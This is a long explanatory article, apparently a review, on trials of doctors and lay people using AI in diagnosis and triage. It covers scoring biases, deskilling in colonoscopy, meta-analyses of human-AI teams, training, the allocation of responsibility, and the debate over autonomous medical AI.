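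Scoring guides that award points for each sensible item reward completeness. If a guide for a suspected stroke has 20 items of equal weight, a plan that omits only the ambulance scores 95% and a plan that consists only of the ambulance scores 5%, although the patient who gets the second plan is probably better off. Adjusting for length, as in the GPT-4 trial on treatment decisions, only partly solves this, because the extra text may contain the action that matters and the adjustment can then remove a real benefit. Giving most of the weight to the few actions that could change the patient's outcome, and deducting points for harmful ones, would address the problem more directly.

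Whether a result counts as a success or a failure can depend on the comparator, meaning what people do without the tool. People who heed 60% of B's alarms have an average cost of 0.94, which is slightly worse than sending everyone to hospital. But if they would all otherwise have stayed at home, at an average cost of 2.00, B has cut their cost by more than half. Comparators in real trials also vary widely, from the search engines in the Oxford trial to the nearly empty reports in the Chinese trial of PreA.

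The writer of a vignette does part of the diagnosis by choosing which facts to include. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care for mild problems far less often when the message included measurements. A study that used only the fuller messages would have made the advice people get at home look much better. One remedy is to test the model twice, first on the full case and then on what users actually told it. The drop between the two scores measures the effect of missing facts, and any further drop in the accuracy of people's decisions comes from how they used the reply. The Oxford team did something similar when it checked how often the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in conversation.

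A model's accuracy and usefulness also depend on the mix of cases. If half of the people in the triage example had emergencies, Model A would be 79% accurate and Model B 88%, reversing their original order. If only 1% had emergencies, the best choice without advice would be to stay at home, with an average loss of 0.20. Only about 4% of B's alarms would be real, so an ideal user would ignore them and B would be worthless. Model A would still reduce the average loss to 0.09. A model that is useful in an emergency department may therefore be useless in an app for worried healthy people.

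### Skill after months of AI use

None of these comparisons accounts for the possibility that using a tool changes a person's own ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The software in their study, which is not a language model, marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

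Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021. For a separate trial, it then turned on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

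The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, this share fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms.

If this was a real loss of skill, it would also distort trials of the software. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it, so AI seems to add about three points. But the rate before its introduction was 28.4%, about three points higher than the later rate with AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomized trials may have appeared because using AI had made doctors in the control groups worse at finding adenomas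 without it. The trial in Kenya may instead have understated the benefit of its tool, because clinicians in the control group could have learned from it before the trial.

But the evidence for a loss of skill is weak. The study compared detection before and after centres introduced AI, and it included no centres that never introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation among the other possible explanations. The centres also became much busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues attribute this mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that tiredness or lack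 of time could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits.

The published figures raise further doubts. About two thirds of the shortfall in detection came from five of the 19 doctors, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Detection fell most at the centres where it had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, did not fall.

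A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
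|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have been less watchful without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to readjust. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in finding small ones. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over nearly two years could have hidden some loss of skill.

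In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool may make good use of the attention this frees. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice without it. In reply, the Polish team describes its study as a source of hypotheses and calls for rigorous trials.

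### What a sound trial should report

- What the control group used, including any AI, and how much AI experience both groups had.
- The model's results on the full case and on the facts that users actually gave it.
- Each person's answer before and after the advice, counted separately for right and wrong advice.
- The action people finally chose, with missed problems and needless care shown separately.
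- The net benefit of those actions over a range of thresholds, for a mix of cases like that in ordinary practice.
- How the scoring treats long answers, harmful suggestions and omissions.
- How well people do without the tool, both before they start using it and after months of use.

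## Which explanations fit the evidence

In most of these trials, people using a model did worse than the model alone. Reviews that pool many such studies find the same pattern but cannot show its cause. The cause matters because doctors disagree about the remedy. Some want better training or software for people who use AI. Others, writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, expect AI to do some medical tasks better without a doctor involved.

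### What the pooled studies found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better alone, but when the AI was better alone, the pair did significantly worse than the AI. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone.

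*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two meta-analyses from the same year, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. On average, clinicians who used a language model did better on several measures of diagnosis than clinicians who didn't. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The risk of bias was substantial, including publication bias, which arises when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

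These findings are compatible. The 2026 analyses compare clinicians with and without a model, while the 2024 analysis compares a person and a model working together with whichever of the two did better alone, which is a much harder standard to meet. That standard is also slightly biased against the pair, because in a small study the better score was probably due partly to luck.

Pooled scores can't show why people don't get the full benefit of the model. A doctor who never noticed a suggestion and one who read and rejected it get the same score. The table lists six possible explanations and what studies should find if each is the main cause.

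| Explanation | Expected finding |
|---|---|
| The facts never reach the model | The loss disappears when the model gets the whole case |
| Users can't pick out the good advice | People accept right and wrong advice about equally often |
| Users give advice the wrong weight | People change their estimates too little or too much, even when they have read the advice |
| Users lack training | Trained users gain more from the same model than untrained ones |
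| Users answer for the result, so they defend their own view | People revise more, and do better, when they share responsibility |
| Vignettes and scoring guides exaggerate the loss | The loss shrinks in real care, or when only the final decision counts |

### Missing facts and unused advice

Missing facts explain much of the loss among members of the public, but not all of it. In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversations with participants than when given the full case, and the participants' final answers included one less often still, by another 34 points. In the German trial, ChatGPT's advice didn't improve people's choices even though it was based on full descriptions.

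For doctors, this explanation is weaker. In the first GPT-4 trial, those who pasted in the whole vignette scored no better than the rest.

There is good evidence that lay people struggle to pick out the right advice. In the Oxford study, the conditions participants listed were barely more accurate than a random choice from the chatbots' suggestions. Doctors do better, but not reliably. In the study of CORA, the system that cites its sources, doctors accepted wrong advice almost as readily as right advice when a citation seemed to support it.

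The advice itself also matters, since people in the German trial did make better choices with Ada, the symptom app.

This evidence does not establish why GPT-4 helped so little in the first trial with doctors. The trial's researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, anchored on their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

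### Too little weight or too much

The radiology study gives the most direct evidence that experts weigh advice wrongly. On average, radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and they double-counted evidence that they and the AI had in common. In Kenya, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the red alerts that reviewers examined.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a machine. According to Medical Economics, it appears in roughly 75% of studies and is strongest among highly trained experts. But other experts follow the machine closely. When the junior specialists read PULSE's answer after writing their own, their final answers and PULSE's were either both right or both wrong in 85% to 94% of cases.

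Doctors therefore have no fixed tendency to trust AI too little or too much. Some users already follow a model too closely while others ignore it, so campaigns to raise or lower trust could easily make matters worse. The amount of trust may not be the main problem. In the re-analysed experiment with law school admission questions, most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

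### Trained doctors in Pakistan

If the problem is that doctors don't know how to use language models, training should help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues trained 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan in AI, including language models, then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o. Both groups could use conventional resources. According to the trial's registry entry, LUMS's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*, the control group could use anything except language models. The doctors had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Experts graded both their reasoning and their diagnoses, as in the first GPT-4 trial.

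Among the 58 doctors who finished, those who used GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those who did not averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it (interval 5.5 to 17.5).

The gain is far larger than the two points in the first GPT-4 trial, and according to the abstract, it underscores "the critical need for AI education". But both groups had taken the training, so this trial measured how much the model helped trained doctors, not how much the training helped. If untrained doctors would have gained 25 points from the same model, training would account for only 2.5 of the 27.5.

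In the table, the lead is the number of points by which the model alone beat doctors working without it. Comparing how much of that lead doctors closed when they used the model gives a rough idea of whether training made a difference.

| | Doctors' gain | Model's lead | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, diagnosis | 2 | 16 | 13% |
| GPT-4, management | 6.5 | 7.3 | 89% |
| Customized GPT-4, AI first | 9.9 | 12 | 83% |
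| CORA, skin disease | 11.8 | 16.7 | 71% |
| GPT-4o, trained doctors in Pakistan | 27.5 | 39 | 71% |

The trained doctors gained about the same share as the doctors in the CORA study, who only had to read an answer and its sources. The trained doctors' gain in points was large mainly because the model was so far ahead of them. Without the model, they scored 42.6%, compared with 74% for the American doctors in the first GPT-4 trial, although the cases may have differed in difficulty.

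These shares are imprecise because both the gain and the lead are uncertain. Even so, the first GPT-4 trial, which critics of human oversight often cite, looks unusual, because in the other four trials the doctors' gain was well over half of the model's lead.

Training also did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice. In Qazi's second trial, errors planted in the AI's advice lowered the scores of doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a test of muscle activity. A trained reader could have noticed that the case given to the doctors included no such test.

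To isolate the effect of training, a trial would need four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with and without the model.

### Who answers for a mistake

Doctors are responsible for their patients, so they may defend their own diagnosis against a model's. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested whether dividing responsibility differently changes how doctors use advice. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 105 licensed doctors through Credamo, a Chinese online research platform. Nine failed attention checks, which left 24 in each of four groups.

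Each doctor diagnosed ten vignettes based on questions from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. After giving a diagnosis and a confidence rating, the doctor saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two disagreed, the doctor could revise. The groups differed only in what the software told them about responsibility, both before the task and during each case:

- Full responsibility: the doctor alone answers for the diagnosis.
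- Equal responsibility: the doctor and the AI's developers share it equally.
- Dynamic responsibility: the software brings up responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagree.
- Control: the software gives no rule about responsibility.

| | Control | Full | Equal | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 59.2% | 59.6% | 49.6% | 71.7% |
| Difference from control in points (95% interval) | – | 0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |
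| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.150 | 0.193 | 0.383 | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they alone were responsible made no detectable difference, perhaps because they already assume this. Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than the others. If defensiveness were the main problem, both groups should have become more accurate, but the dynamic group finished 22 points ahead of the equal group. Sharing responsibility may make doctors more willing to change their answers without helping them choose which ones to change.

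Liu and Wu suggest that doctors check less carefully when they share responsibility, but their study did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The dynamic version may have worked simply because a message at the moment of disagreement prompts the doctor to look again. No group received such a prompt without a mention of responsibility. The doctors also faced no real liability for mistakes.

The dynamic group's confidence gap of 0.040 is puzzling. Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctness, which is either 0 or 1. The group got 28% of its answers wrong, so if the definition applied to each case, these doctors' average confidence in their wrong answers would have been at most 14%. The figure makes more sense as average confidence minus average accuracy, which would measure overconfidence.

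The equal group revised more often than the control group but ended up less accurate. This is also hard to explain unless GPT-5.2 was often wrong or the difference was due to chance. GPT-5.2's own score on the ten cases would make the trial easier to interpret.

The researchers filed their plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor accepted this because the risk of bias seemed low, but advised readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully. Each group had only 24 doctors, so another trial is needed to confirm the 12.5-point gain from changing a message.

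### Vignettes and scoring guides

The way researchers score answers clearly affects the size of the loss. In the Oxford trial, the loss was about 60 points for naming conditions but 12 for choosing where to seek care. The scoring in the first GPT-4 trial favoured thorough writing.

But scoring can't explain the whole loss. The CORA study used multiple-choice questions, where long answers earn nothing extra, and doctors still scored about five points below the model. Scoring also doesn't explain why participants in the Oxford study who had a chatbot named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, since both groups had the same cases and scoring.

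Vignettes may also hide what doctors contribute. An unsigned comment published with an essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that someone has already checked the facts in a written case, so the doctor has nothing to correct. Real records contain mistakes, and the commenter describes a record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The comment also cites a 2025 experiment in which models repeated or elaborated on a single planted false detail in 50% to 82% of their outputs. A doctor who caught such errors would add value that ordinary vignettes can't measure, but the comment gives no figures for how often doctors catch them.

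### The argument for AI without a doctor

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" in *JAMA*. They predict that AI will be ready to work without a doctor in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Their argument has three premises.

The first claim is that AI already outperforms doctors at five tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Medical Economics describes the main evidence. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, and its cost per case was 19.1% lower. In a 2023 trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their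 insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Some of these comparisons favour the AI. The doctors in the Microsoft study worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The insulin trial involved real patients, but adjusting a dose towards a numerical target is much narrower than most medical decisions.

The second premise, from the 106-experiment meta-analysis, is that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, a person who corrects the AI tends to make the results worse. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) cites the first GPT-4 trial as the main clinical example. In that trial, the model scored 92% and doctors who used it scored 76%. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

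The third premise is that doctors will remain poor supervisors of AI. They tend to distrust algorithms and may lose the skills needed to check them, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. But the evidence for this loss is weak, and the later Norwegian study found no lasting decline.

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that some studies still favour doctors, and that robots can't yet perform most procedures. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, but epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced several of the models they rely on. Two of the four writers have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai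 and OpenAI.

### Replies from doctors

The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he cites the Oxford trial as evidence that patients don't know which facts matter. He also compares doctors to a hotel doorman, whose obvious job is to open the door but who does other useful things that a hotel may notice only after replacing him.

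In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the Oxford trial "just a bad study" because its participants described someone else's symptoms. They argue that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so. This is a fair criticism of the role-play, but real patients also leave things out. In Google's *SymptomAI* study, where people described their own symptoms, the chatbot's diagnoses were more accurate when it asked follow-up questions. The Oxford result therefore applies more to chatbots that let the user lead the conversation than to systems designed to interview patients.

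In a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, an AI interviewed each patient online and recommended treatment. The doctors could see the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse. The study gives better evidence than vignettes do that AI can collect the facts it needs, but weaker evidence that doctors make good advice worse. The doctors may not have read the recommendations, since the Boston study of AMIE found that doctors don't always read what they have access to.

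In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that most of the evidence concerns processes, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and that better processes don't always make patients healthier. His example is the Kenyan trial, where ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans improved but treatment failure did not clearly change. The claim that a supervising doctor keeps patients safe also needs evidence from patient outcomes.

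Other replies are about what patients want and who should be responsible. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that however accurate AI becomes, a human must weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. Their argument may be a good reason to keep a doctor in charge, but it doesn't show that the doctor makes decisions more accurate. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling doctors that they were fully responsible had no clear effect on accuracy.

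Prasad finds the *JAMA* claim plausible but sees little use in arguing about forecasts. He also doubts that patients' need for human contact protects doctors' current jobs, since a nurse with a good bedside manner who works with an AI could provide that contact.

### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

Emanuel argues in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that the better AI gets, the more often doctors will be wrong when they overrule it. In the CORA study, doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34%), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%). The table illustrates Emanuel's argument by applying those two rates to models of different accuracy.

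| Model alone | Model errors that doctors correct, per 1,000 cases | Right answers that doctors lose, per 1,000 cases | Doctors with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 101 | 73 | 72.8% |
| 87.5% (CORA) | 42 | 91 | 82.6% |
| 97% | 10 | 101 | 87.9% |

When the model is weak, these doctors improve on its answers. Once its accuracy passes about 76%, they change more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the gap between its accuracy and theirs grows as it improves. But the doctors' accuracy with the model also rises, from 72.8% to 87.9%, so a stronger model can still help patients.

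A better model would probably change both rates. Doctors might learn to overrule it less often, as radiologists did over two years with the AI that flags blood clots. But a strong model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so doctors might also correct fewer of them. A direct test would give similar doctors the same cases with either an older or a newer model. Comparisons between existing trials can't replace this test, because the cases, doctors and software all differ. In the trial with GPT-5.4, doctors who used AI still scored below leading models alone, so a newer model doesn't automatically close the gap.

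### The case for better-designed teams

The software can also change how often doctors miss right answers. *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of the paper by Everett and colleagues, starts from the 16-point gap in the first GPT-4 trial, which Emanuel and colleagues cite. Doctors using a customized GPT-4 came within 2 to 5 points of the model's mean score, so much of the earlier gap may have come from the ordinary chat window and users' inexperience.

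If a doctor working with the model is only as accurate as the model alone, accuracy doesn't justify paying for the doctor's time. To do better than the model, doctors need to recognise its mistakes or have information it lacks, such as findings from examining the patient. Liu and Wu's dynamic version directs doctors' attention to cases where they and the model disagree, where a second look could matter most. It can't help when the doctor and the model make the same mistake.

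Hospitals could also divide cases between the AI and doctors, as in the policy Agarwal and colleagues calculated for radiology. Radiologists would then have fewer chances to overrule the AI where it is reliable, and its least useful predictions would not influence them.
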